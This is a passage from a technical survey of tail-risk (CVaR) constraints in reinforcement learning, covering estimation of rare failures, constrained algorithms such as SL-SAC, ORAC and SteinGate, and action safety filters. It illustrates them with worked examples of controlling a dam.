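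*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that when the state includes the running quantity, some deterministic policy achieves the lowest CVaR of any policy, including randomized ones. Some problems don't need the running quantity in the state. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), for example, the only decision is when to stop, and the result depends only on the date and the state at that moment.

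### Spreading out the training signal

In the formulation of Bäuerle and Ott, the controller learns the excess only at the end of the run. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, charge for it as it arises. If the remaining allowance is $b$ and the next step costs $c$, their charge, leaving out discounting and written in terms of cost, is

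$$\max(c - b, 0) - \max(-b, 0).$$

This is how much the step increases the excess. For example, if $s$ is 10 and four months bring 4, 5, 3 and 2 flood days, the old method applies a penalty of 4 at the end, while the new one applies monthly penalties of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The total is the same, but the algorithm now receives each part of the penalty in the month that caused it.

The change also fixes a mathematical problem in runs without a fixed end. The old recursion has no cost term, only a discounted estimate of what comes later, so an estimate of zero everywhere satisfies it. Repeated updates shrink any bounded starting estimate towards zero. The correct solution is unbounded, so the old method reaches it only from carefully chosen starting estimates. Muni and colleagues prove that their version converges to the right answer from any bounded estimate.

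The running quantity is continuous, so the method divides it into a grid and bounds the resulting error. If the loss per step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the grid needs to cover at most −100 to 100. A spacing of 0.1 then multiplies the number of states by about 2,000. In return, one training run produces policies for every value of α.

This makes CVaR easier to optimise but does not change what a CVaR limit permits. It also helps less with a single sudden catastrophe than with losses that accumulate. The algorithm now receives the penalty for a draining in the month it happens instead of at the end of the decade, but it still cannot learn from a draining until one occurs.

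### Risk measured period by period

Some methods avoid the running total by applying CVaR at each step to the immediate cost plus the risk of everything that follows. This is called nested risk. It has a simple recursion, but it is a different quantity from static risk, which is the CVaR of the whole run.

Suppose each month has a 10 per cent chance of one flood day, independently of the other months, and α is also 10 per cent. The worst tenth of years average 3.3 flood days. The nested CVaR is 12, because it is calculated as if every month fell in its own worst tenth. Muni and colleagues note that nested risk is harder to interpret and often leads to overly conservative policies.

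Nested CVaR can also be too lenient. If the chance of draining is 1 per cent a month and only the first draining counts, the static CVaR over ten months is 0.96 and the nested CVaR is 0.65. This policy would meet a limit of 0.7 on nested CVaR but exceed the same limit on static CVaR, so a designer can't safely substitute one measure for the other.

In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the plant has settled into steady operation. Their algorithm needs no running total and no model of the plant. If α is 10 per cent, it raises its estimate of the VaR by 0.9 of a step whenever a cost exceeds the estimate and lowers it by 0.1 of a step otherwise. The estimate stops drifting when 10 per cent of costs are above it. Two slower updates adjust the action values and the policy. Under certain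 conditions, the policy converges to a deterministic one that is at least locally optimal.

As Wang and colleagues point out, this measure does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. One flood day in every hundred days and ten consecutive flood days in every thousand have the same long-run CVaR, though a town might survive the first pattern and not the second. The measure is also unsuitable for permanent damage. If a dam has any constant monthly risk of destroying the town, it will eventually do so, and the long-run CVaR is the same whether that takes ten years or ten thousand. The algorithm also keeps a small probability of taking each available action while it learns, so on a real dam the available actions must not include full opening.

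### Counting clean runs

All these definitions assume that the designer knows the probabilities. In practice, the designer estimates them from runs, and it takes very many runs to estimate the probability of a rare failure.

If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

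$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The designer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. If one run fails, the upper bound on that probability rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the designer needs about 47,000 runs in total. Fifty years without a failure at a real dam show only that the yearly probability of failure is below about 6 per cent.

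The runs must be independent, and the policy must stay the same throughout. If the designer retrains the controller after each failure and repeats the test until no run fails, the bound no longer holds, because even a bad controller will eventually pass if it is tested enough times. A bound from 30,000 clean runs in a simulator applies only to the simulator and doesn't cover faults it leaves out, such as a jammed gate.

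Estimating CVaR directly is no easier. Suppose a catastrophe of size $L$ has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the designer estimates the CVaR from 1,000 runs with α at 0.1 per cent. The true value is $0.1L$. About 90 per cent of the time, none of the runs contains the catastrophe and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is $L$, ten times too high.

Enwerem and colleagues smooth the sample by replacing each observed cost with a small bell curve. The curves fill the gaps between observations but extend only slightly beyond the largest one. They warn that more samples may not improve accuracy much when the tail is heavy, meaning that very large costs are relatively common.

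### Extrapolating from smaller floods

Extreme value theory estimates very rare outcomes from the pattern of moderately rare ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, apply it to CVaR. They choose a threshold $u$, fit a curve to all the costs above it, and extend the curve to costs that few or no runs have reached. For many distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

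$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how slowly it falls. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential curve, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin calculate both from the average excess $\bar{y}$ and the variance $S^2$ of the excesses:

$$\hat{\xi} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{\bar{y}^2}{S^2}\Big), \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \bar{y}\,(1-\hat{\xi}).$$

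The CVaR then follows from the fitted curve, with $r = P(X>u)/\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big[1 + \frac{r^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\Big].$$

Suppose a simulator runs a dam for 10,000 years and records each year's peak flow past the town. The peak exceeds 50 cubic metres a second in 500 of those years, by 10 on average. No peak reaches 150, the level at which the town floods. With α at 0.1 per cent, a direct estimate of CVaR would use only the 10 worst years, but the fitted curve uses all 500. The curve's estimate depends on how much the amounts above 50 vary.

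| Standard deviation of the excesses | Shape ξ | CVaR of peak flow | Yearly chance of more than 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 0 | 99 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 12.9 | 0.2 | 119 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 22.4 | 0.4 | 155 | 1 in 3,300 |

The CVaR estimates differ by about half, but the estimated chances of flooding the town differ by a factor of more than 100. The standard deviation depends heavily on the few largest floods in the sample, so a designer should report a range instead of a single probability.

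A low threshold leaves more data, but the curve may not fit it, while a high threshold leaves too little data for an accurate fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin try 20 thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles and choose one using goodness-of-fit tests. If none is acceptable, they use the direct estimate instead. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) had already used the approach for policies with few parameters, and the new version extends it to neural networks.

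They tested it on a financial problem. A trader has sold an option that pays out if a share now worth 100 is above 140 after 63 trading days, and the share price occasionally jumps. A neural network decides each day how many shares to hold to offset the possible payout. They trained two otherwise identical networks to minimise CVaR with α at 0.1 per cent, one using the direct estimate and the other using the fitted tail.

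On 100,000 ordinary test runs, the direct estimate and the fitted tail performed almost the same, with 95th-percentile losses of 6.23 and 6.11. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested them on 3,000 runs from the most extreme 0.1 per cent of market outcomes. On these runs, the fitted tail reduced the average loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114.27 to 84.36. The advantage persisted with training samples of 50,000 to 400,000 runs.

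Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this doesn't show an equal reduction in overall risk. The extreme test selects runs by the size of the option's payout, and these may not be the runs in which each network loses most. In a separate training comparison, the two methods reached similar CVaRs after about 20 of the 50 rounds, although the fitted-tail method reached them faster and varied less between repetitions.

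The proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that the excesses follow the Pareto curve exactly, that ξ is below ½ and that the number of excesses keeps growing. Passing a goodness-of-fit test doesn't establish that the excesses follow the curve exactly. It is also hard to check with this method whether ξ is below ½, because the formula for $\hat{\xi}$ always gives a value below ½. If the true tail is heavier, the method can seriously underestimate the risk.

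For a dam, the most important assumption is that the catastrophe is a larger version of events already in the sample. Peak flow may satisfy this, because the rain that causes moderate floods also causes severe ones. Financial damage may not, since it can jump when water tops a wall, so it is safer to fit the curve to peak flow and then calculate the damage from it. The sizes of ordinary floods can't be used to estimate how often the controller will open the gates fully because of one unusual sensor reading.

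## Training a controller under a tail-risk limit

Estimating the CVaR of a fixed policy takes many runs. During training the policy keeps changing, so the algorithm has to estimate the tail from recent runs and use that rough estimate to decide which actions to discourage. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes an algorithm, SL-SAC, that contains all the usual steps.

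### One pass through the loop

SL-SAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside networks (the critics) that estimate the consequences of each action. The policy is random during training and receives an entropy bonus.

Suppose the controller runs a simulated dam, and the worst 10 per cent of years must average at most 10 flood days each. The algorithm first collects simulated runs, storing each day's state, water release, reward and whether a flood occurred. It also keeps a separate list of the total flood days in each recent year.

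It then trains a quantile critic on the stored days. The critic's output $Z(s,a;\tau)$ is the level that the future cost stays below with probability $\tau$, after release $a$ in state $s$. For each stored day, the algorithm calculates the error

$$\delta = c + \gamma Z(s',a';\tau') - Z(s,a;\tau),$$

which is today's cost plus the discounted estimate for tomorrow, minus today's estimate. The levels $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are random draws between 0 and 1. At $\tau = 0.9$, a positive error pushes the estimate up nine times as hard as a negative error of the same size pushes it down. The estimate therefore settles roughly where costs exceed it 10 per cent of the time.

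To get the tail, the algorithm averages $N$ of the critic's outputs at levels drawn from the worst fraction:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} Z(s,a;\tau_k), \qquad \tau_k \text{ between } 1-\alpha \text{ and } 1.$$

The policy update then favours actions with a high value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a),$$

plus the entropy bonus, where $Q$ is the expected reward. Suppose a release of 50 earns 12 more than a release of 40, but its tail estimate is 14 flood days instead of 5. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1, the larger release scores better, because its extra penalty is only 9. If $\lambda$ is 2, the extra penalty is 18 and the smaller release scores better.

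Finally, the algorithm updates the multiplier from the list of yearly totals:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\text{recent totals}] - b)\big).$$

This update resembles C-PG's, with step size $\eta$, but it uses the worst recent years instead of the average cost. The loop then repeats with the new policy.

Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $e$, its CVaR estimate is wrong by at most $e/\sqrt{\alpha}$. If $e$ is 1 flood day, the estimate can be wrong by up to about 3 days for the worst 10 per cent of outcomes ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 32 days for the worst 0.1 per cent ($\alpha = 0.001$). The bound doesn't guarantee that the critic will become accurate, and an engineer can't calculate $e$ without knowing the true distribution.

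SL-SAC had the lowest average cost in seven of ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with costs. But only average costs are reported for these tasks, so the results don't show how well the algorithm limited tail risk.

### Where each step can fail

The first weakness is that bad runs are scarce. A list of 100 recent years will usually miss a rare catastrophe, and until one appears, the multiplier is adjusted as if it were impossible. When a year with 200 flood days enters the list, it adds about 20 to the estimate at once. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that runs are also often correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent runs would.

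The critic can also miss rare catastrophes. Some critics output a fixed set of quantiles, such as 16 evenly spaced ones, with the highest at about 97 per cent. Even a perfect critic of this kind would give no sign of a catastrophe with a probability of 1 per cent. A common remedy is to train more often on the stored data with the worst outcomes, but unless the algorithm corrects for this, the critic learns from data in which those outcomes are more frequent than they are in the plant.

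The multiplier can also be unstable, because it reacts to costs that have already occurred. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a multiplier that adjusted itself. The robot reached a return of 2,715 during training, but the final policy was useless, with a return of −628, even though it met the tail limit. With a fixed multiplier, three training runs averaged 2,656 and also met the limit. They caution that one unstable run doesn't show that fixed multipliers are better in general. Somebody also has to find the right value for a fixed multiplier by trial and error, as with Askew's fine for reservoir failures.

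Another problem is that the critic usually discounts costs, while the people below the dam are affected by the undiscounted total. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps contains 25 violations. Measured from the start of the run, their discounted total is about 22 if they all come at the beginning, 3 if they come at regular intervals, and almost zero if they all come at the end. The algorithm still penalises late violations when it evaluates late states. But if each step is a day and the controller overfills the reservoir in January, causing a flood 300 days later, the flood gets only 5 per cent of its full weight when the algorithm evaluates the January decision.

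The critic also estimates only the remaining cost from each state. Bäuerle and Ott showed that the right action under a CVaR limit can depend on the cost so far, which this critic doesn't take as an input. The policy update therefore penalises the tail of the discounted remaining cost, while the multiplier responds to the tail of the total cost, and the two can conflict. Both tails are also those of the noisy policy, while the plant will usually run the noiseless one.

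### From percentile gradients to quantile critics

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) presented an early method in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. It adjusts the policy using complete sampled runs and handles the CVaR limit with a Lagrange multiplier. According to Keswani and colleagues, methods of this kind typically give very noisy estimates of the direction in which to change the policy. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) also object that nobody has shown how the solution with the multiplier relates to the solution of the original constrained problem.

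Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, added a critic that estimates the tail for each state and action. One version assumes that future costs follow a bell curve, so the critic needs to learn only their average and variance. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong for catastrophes. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise costs nothing. At a lenient setting, which covers the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, the bell curve gives a CVaR of 18, while the true value is 10. At a strict setting, which covers the worst 1 per cent, it gives 28, far below the true value of 100.

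Later versions of WCSAC replaced the bell curve with quantiles. They still updated the multiplier from the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimated the tail early in training, the penalty stayed too weak. SL-SAC avoids this by updating the multiplier from the totals of completed runs, but its policy update still relies on the critic. A higher multiplier strengthens the penalty on actions with a high estimated risk, but it doesn't correct the estimate when the critic scores a dangerous action as safe.

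### Exploring more boldly

A strict tail limit can stop a learner from finding a safe policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze with two routes. The short route has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long route always has a cost of 4. The limit is 5 for the worst 5 per cent of runs. If a guard is present 10 or 15 per cent of the time, the short route exceeds that limit and the long route stays within it.

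WCSAC often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to cautious exploration, because the learner overestimated the cost of the long route. An overestimate of just over 1 would make that route appear to break the limit, and a learner that avoids the route never collects the data that would correct the error.

Their method, ORAC, changes how the controller collects runs. It trains several critics and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the learner knows little about an action. During exploration, it shifts each action towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated tail cost. The reward estimate is the critics' average plus a bonus, and the cost estimate is their average minus a bonus. Both bonuses grow with the disagreement, which makes the learner more optimistic about unfamiliar actions. The deployed policy doesn't use these bonuses.

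With a guard probability of 15 per cent, ORAC found the long route in all ten training runs and WCSAC found it in six. At 10 per cent, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. The differences were small on two robot navigation tasks. At the stricter setting, which averages the worst quarter of runs, ORAC just met the limit of 10 on the easier task. On the harder task, ORAC reached 12.7 and WCSAC reached 11.4.

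ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, as McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes the best about unfamiliar actions, which is reasonable in a simulator but would be reckless with real gates.

### Limiting the worst moments

Lee and colleagues apply the limit to individual steps instead of whole runs, so the state doesn't need a running total. They pool the steps from all runs, giving later steps less weight, and limit the CVaR of that pool. Their framework covers a family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents, which includes CVaR. In terms of cost, the method uses the usual CVaR formula to replace each step's cost $c$ with $t + \max(c - t, 0)/\alpha$. For a fixed $t$, this is an ordinary cost, and any standard algorithm can train a policy to limit its average. An outer loop then adjusts $t$ and the multiplier.

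This measure suits a quantity such as the flow past a town, where the worst 1 per cent of days matter. But like long-run CVaR, it doesn't distinguish scattered bad days from clustered ones. If each step's cost can only be 0 or 1, the limit is again just a stricter limit on the average.

The method has stronger theoretical guarantees than most of its kind. For a fixed $t$, the duality gap is zero if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Lee and colleagues extend this result to the best $t$ by assuming that such a policy exists for every $t$ in a range around it. That range is unknown in practice, so the algorithm searches without it. Lee and colleagues also prove that the outer loop approaches a point where small changes bring little improvement, if the objective is smooth and the inner algorithm's errors are bounded. The policy at that point may not be the best one, or even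 safe.

On four navigation tasks, the constrained controller had no violations in its last ten episodes, while an unconstrained controller averaged between 38 and 207. The constrained controller earned less reward on three of the tasks. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence, since a controller that has violations in a quarter of its episodes would still complete ten without any about 6 per cent of the time.

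### Comparing costs with a safe reference

The designer specifies an acceptable distribution of run costs (the reference distribution), and SteinGate measures how far recent runs depart from it instead of estimating the tail directly. The algorithm divides each run's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The reference distribution has three parts: a share of runs with no cost, a small permitted share at or over the budget, and a smooth curve for the costs in between.

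The algorithm calculates

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h(C)] + w D,$$

where $h$ gives more weight to high costs, $D$ measures the departure from the reference, and $w$ sets how cautious the test is. Too many runs over budget or too few free of cost both increase $D$. For the runs in between, the algorithm uses the kernelised Stein discrepancy, a formula that compares a sample with a curve without first estimating the distribution behind the sample. If $U$ is within a set threshold, the next policy update pursues reward. Otherwise it only reduces cost. No multiplier has to balance the two.

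Chemingui and colleagues prove that a small update keeps the risk within its limit with high probability if $w$ is large enough. The risk in the theorem is the average of $h$, not CVaR. The required $w$ is inversely proportional to a lower estimate of how far the runs depart from the reference, so it becomes very large when the runs match the reference closely.

For a dam, SteinGate's main drawback is that it caps costs. With a budget of 10 flood days, it treats a year with 11 flood days the same as a year with 200. It therefore controls how often runs exceed the budget, much like a chance constraint, but discards the information about severity that was the reason for choosing CVaR.

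Their experiments included PointGoal1, in which a small robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. In the last fifth of training, 98.7 per cent of SteinGate's runs stayed within the budget of 25, with an average return of 9.8 in those runs. A method that fits an extreme-value curve to the tail did equally well on safety but had a return of only 3.7. A method that limits average cost had a return of 19.2 but kept 26 per cent of its runs within budget. These figures don't establish SteinGate's CVaR, because if the remaining 1.3 per cent of runs had a cost of 200 each, they alone would push the average of the worst tenth above 25.

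### Searching before each action

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) applies a tail limit to planning. Before each decision, Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. The paper's first version, CVaR-MCTS, penalizes an action when its estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining budget. The second, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin that shrinks as the search visits a state more often.

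The guarantee for CVaR-MCTS depends on the number of visits. If the estimated CVaR meets the limit, the true CVaR exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ once each point in the tree has at least

$$\frac{4}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

visits, where $K$ is the number of cost limits and each step costs at most 1. With one limit, 95 per cent confidence and an error of 1, this is about 1,500 visits for the worst 10 per cent and 15 million for the worst 0.1 per cent. Surprisingly, the formula doesn't include the length of the run, although longer runs allow a wider range of total costs. The guarantee for W-MCTS requires a constant that describes the initial error of the model, and Zhang and colleagues say that they didn't use it in their experiments.

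In four simulated traffic scenes, with 30 runs each, W-MCTS had the highest reward and the lowest tail cost of seven methods. On a motorway, its CVaR was 0.24, compared with 0.70 for ordinary tree search. These costs are on a scale from 0 to 1, but the budget is given as 4 for a run of 20 steps, so the results can be used to rank the methods but not to tell which ones met the limit.

When harm is irreversible, the designer might do without the cost distribution. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, train an emergency controller to maximise the chance of staying in a set of safe states, even if the regular controller takes the worst possible actions. Under a fixed policy, the chance of staying safe for $n$ steps shrinks roughly as $\Lambda^n$, so they train the emergency controller to maximise $\Lambda$. They prove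 convergence for a finite number of states, assuming among other things that the plant can move from any safe state to any other. But the largest achievable $\Lambda$ may be too low for a plant that has to run for decades.

### How standard algorithms perform in their worst runs

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether limits on average cost also control costs in the worst episodes. They trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new layout of obstacles in each episode. The policies always took the mean action instead of sampling. Every step with a violation adds to an episode's cost, and the budget is 25. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its ten worst episodes is at most 25.

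| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
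| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only the CPO result fits the paper's title. CPO met the average limit with a cost of 19, but its tail cost was 139 and it hardly performed the task. In the other eight rows, the average cost was also over budget, so the algorithms had failed to enforce even the limit they were designed for.

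Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. One switched to reducing danger whenever it predicted that the robot couldn't stay safe. Another gave the policy its remaining budget as an input. The third raised the multiplier based on the worst recent episodes, and the fourth used a quantile critic. They trained 38 controllers in all, each with a single random seed, and none of those they evaluated was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so even a well-aimed penalty discourages the task.

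The result was different for locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot has to move forward and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC, which uses a fixed multiplier for each task, and compared it with SAC-Lagrangian.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
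| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d. Neither method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

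The tail-risk penalty doesn't seem to explain OQ-SAC's success. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where SAC-Lagrangian had the worst tails, OQ-SAC was equally safe when it penalised average cost instead, and on Hopper it also earned more reward that way. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both tasks when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a stricter budget of 5 or 10, though they tried this with only one seed. An engineer could therefore start by tightening the average limit and measuring the tail before adding a quantile critic.

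### Why some tails are easier to control

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, where a robot can stay below the speed limit and still cover a lot of ground, all 200 episodes in one test were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes also had high returns, but they made up only 7 per cent of the total. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had returns near zero.

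This is an association across eight tasks, and every task with a controllable tail involved locomotion. A test on PointGoal1 varied the number of hazards to separate their effect from that of the type of task. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 7 and the tail cost reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit the pattern. Its return was −0.4 and its tail cost was 116, although 94 per cent of its episodes were within budget. Each setting had only one seed and none was tail-safe, so the test can't show what makes a tail controllable.

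The other evidence is also limited, because most results come from three training runs and each tail estimate rests on ten episodes. The failures on PointGoal1 do not prove that the task is impossible. Lee and colleagues report a return of 13.6 with no violations in the last ten episodes, and SteinGate kept nearly all its runs within the same budget with a return of about 10. Both trained for 10 million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming used 1 million, which may explain some of the difference. However, neither Lee and colleagues nor SteinGate reports the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs.

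### What remains without action noise

The policies in these tests always took the mean action, so random draws by the controller can't explain the bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming didn't run the same policies with the noise switched on, so their results don't show whether removing it made the tail better or worse. They do show that removing it didn't eliminate bad episodes. The layout still changed from one episode to the next, and the trained networks still made mistakes that some layouts exposed more than others.

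At a dam, the weather corresponds to the layout. A deterministic controller might handle most years well but fail whenever a wet spring follows a full reservoir. Tetteh and Fleming generated each test episode from a recorded seed, so anyone with the trained policy can replay the ten worst episodes. An engineer could replay a dam controller's ten worst simulated years in the same way.

In navigation, the episodes with the most violations accumulated them over much of the run, so these benchmarks are weak evidence about the risk of a single ruinous action. A step inside a hazard typically uses 1 unit of a 25-unit budget. A policy could therefore take such a step in every episode and still count as tail-safe, even if the step represented opening the gates fully and flooding the town.

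## Checking each action before it reaches the plant

Training under a tail limit makes a controller less likely to choose dangerous actions, but it can still choose them. A safety filter keeps those actions from reaching the plant by replacing any proposed action outside the safe action set, which contains the actions that keep the plant within its limits from its current state. If the set excludes fully opening the gates, even a random policy behind the filter cannot drain the reservoir.

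Suppose a reservoir holds 50 units of water. Its capacity is 100, and storage must never fall below 20. The operator expects an inflow of at least 5 and at most 40 over the next day. By the water balance, storage stays within both limits if the release $a$ satisfies

$$s + w_{\max} - s_{\max} \;\le\; a \;\le\; s + w_{\min} - s_{\min}.$$

The lower limit is −10, which excludes nothing, and the upper limit is 35.

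A Gaussian policy with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 exceeds the safe limit of 35 on 16 per cent of its draws. The designer could remove the noise and always release 30. Alternatively, projection replaces each unsafe draw with the nearest safe release, here 35, while truncation redraws until the result is safe. The table also shows what happens if training has gone slightly wrong and the policy's mean is 38.

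| Treatment | Mean 30: draws above 35 | Mean 30: average release | Mean 38: draws above 35 | Mean 38: average release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 30.0 | 73% | 38.0 |
| Noise removed | 0% | 30.0 | 100% | 38.0 |
| Projection | 0% | 29.6 | 0% | 34.2 |
| Truncation | 0% | 28.6 | 0% | 31.9 |

Removing the noise makes the policy safe only if its mean was already safe. Projection and truncation work whether or not the mean is safe, and the release can still vary.

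Under projection, the policy with a mean of 30 releases exactly 35 on 16 per cent of days, which leaves no margin if the inflow estimate is slightly too high. Truncation spreads that probability over the whole safe range, but it can take many draws. It needs 3.6 on average with a mean of 38 and would need about 32,000 with a mean of 55, so the software needs a default release in case it runs out of attempts.

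### A filter that looks one step ahead

For a single reservoir, the safe action set follows from the water balance. In a plant with many temperatures and pressures, the engineer may not have such an equation. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned one from data, with data-centre cooling and robots in mind. Their model predicts how an action $a$ will change a safety signal $c$, such as a temperature:

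$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

A small neural network calculates the coefficients $g(s)$ from the present state. It needs only records of single steps, so the engineer does not have to know what policy produced them. The filter then finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps every predicted signal below its limit $C$. If at most one limit binds at a time, the answer is

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big).$$

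The numerator is the predicted excess. If a dam's two gates have proposed releases of 20 and 18 and the total must not exceed 35, the excess is 3, so the filter reduces each release by 1.5. The closest action is not necessarily the best one, since closing one gate might reduce power output far less than closing the other. If several limits bind at once, correcting for one can leave another broken.

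Before anyone used the formula on a dam, it would also need a term for how storage changes when the controller does nothing. Without one, it predicts that storage will stay the same when the release is zero. In the example, ignoring the inflow of 5 makes the check on the minimum level more cautious, because it lowers the permitted release to 30. The same omission is dangerous for the maximum level. At a storage of 95 and a release of zero, the formula predicts 95, although an inflow of 10 would make the reservoir overflow.

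Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They fitted the model to 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. The filtered controllers had no violations in any of the ten training runs per task. They also tried penalizing controllers for coming within a set distance of the walls, but none of the six distances they tried eliminated violations. On the spaceship tasks, only the filtered controller learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

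These simulations had predictable dynamics, and the filter had a margin for error. It began correcting the ball's movements a tenth of the way in from each wall, and the spaceship's at a twentieth of the corridor's width. Dalal and colleagues also found that when they collected the data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions fitted better but the filter performed worse. An engineer should therefore test the filter as well as measure the model's error.

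They argue that checking one step ahead is enough for physical systems whose actions have relatively short-term consequences, provided that the limits include some slack. Releasing water from a reservoir in a drought has longer-lasting consequences. Suppose the town needs at least 8 units of water a day, the inflow is 5, and storage must stay at or above 20. The one-step check permits a release of 35, which lowers storage from 50 to 20. The next day, the town can't get its 8 units because any release above 5 would take storage below the minimum. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the limits now from states in which the policy will continue to satisfy them.

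### Looking further ahead

A control barrier function slows the approach to a limit. The engineer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is positive or zero in safe states and negative elsewhere, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s_t)$$

for every credible disturbance, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. For the minimum level, $h$ could be storage minus 20, which is now 30. With $\kappa$ at 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth each day, so storage must stay at or above 44 tomorrow and the release may not exceed 11. With $\kappa$ at 1, the condition is the same as the one-step check.

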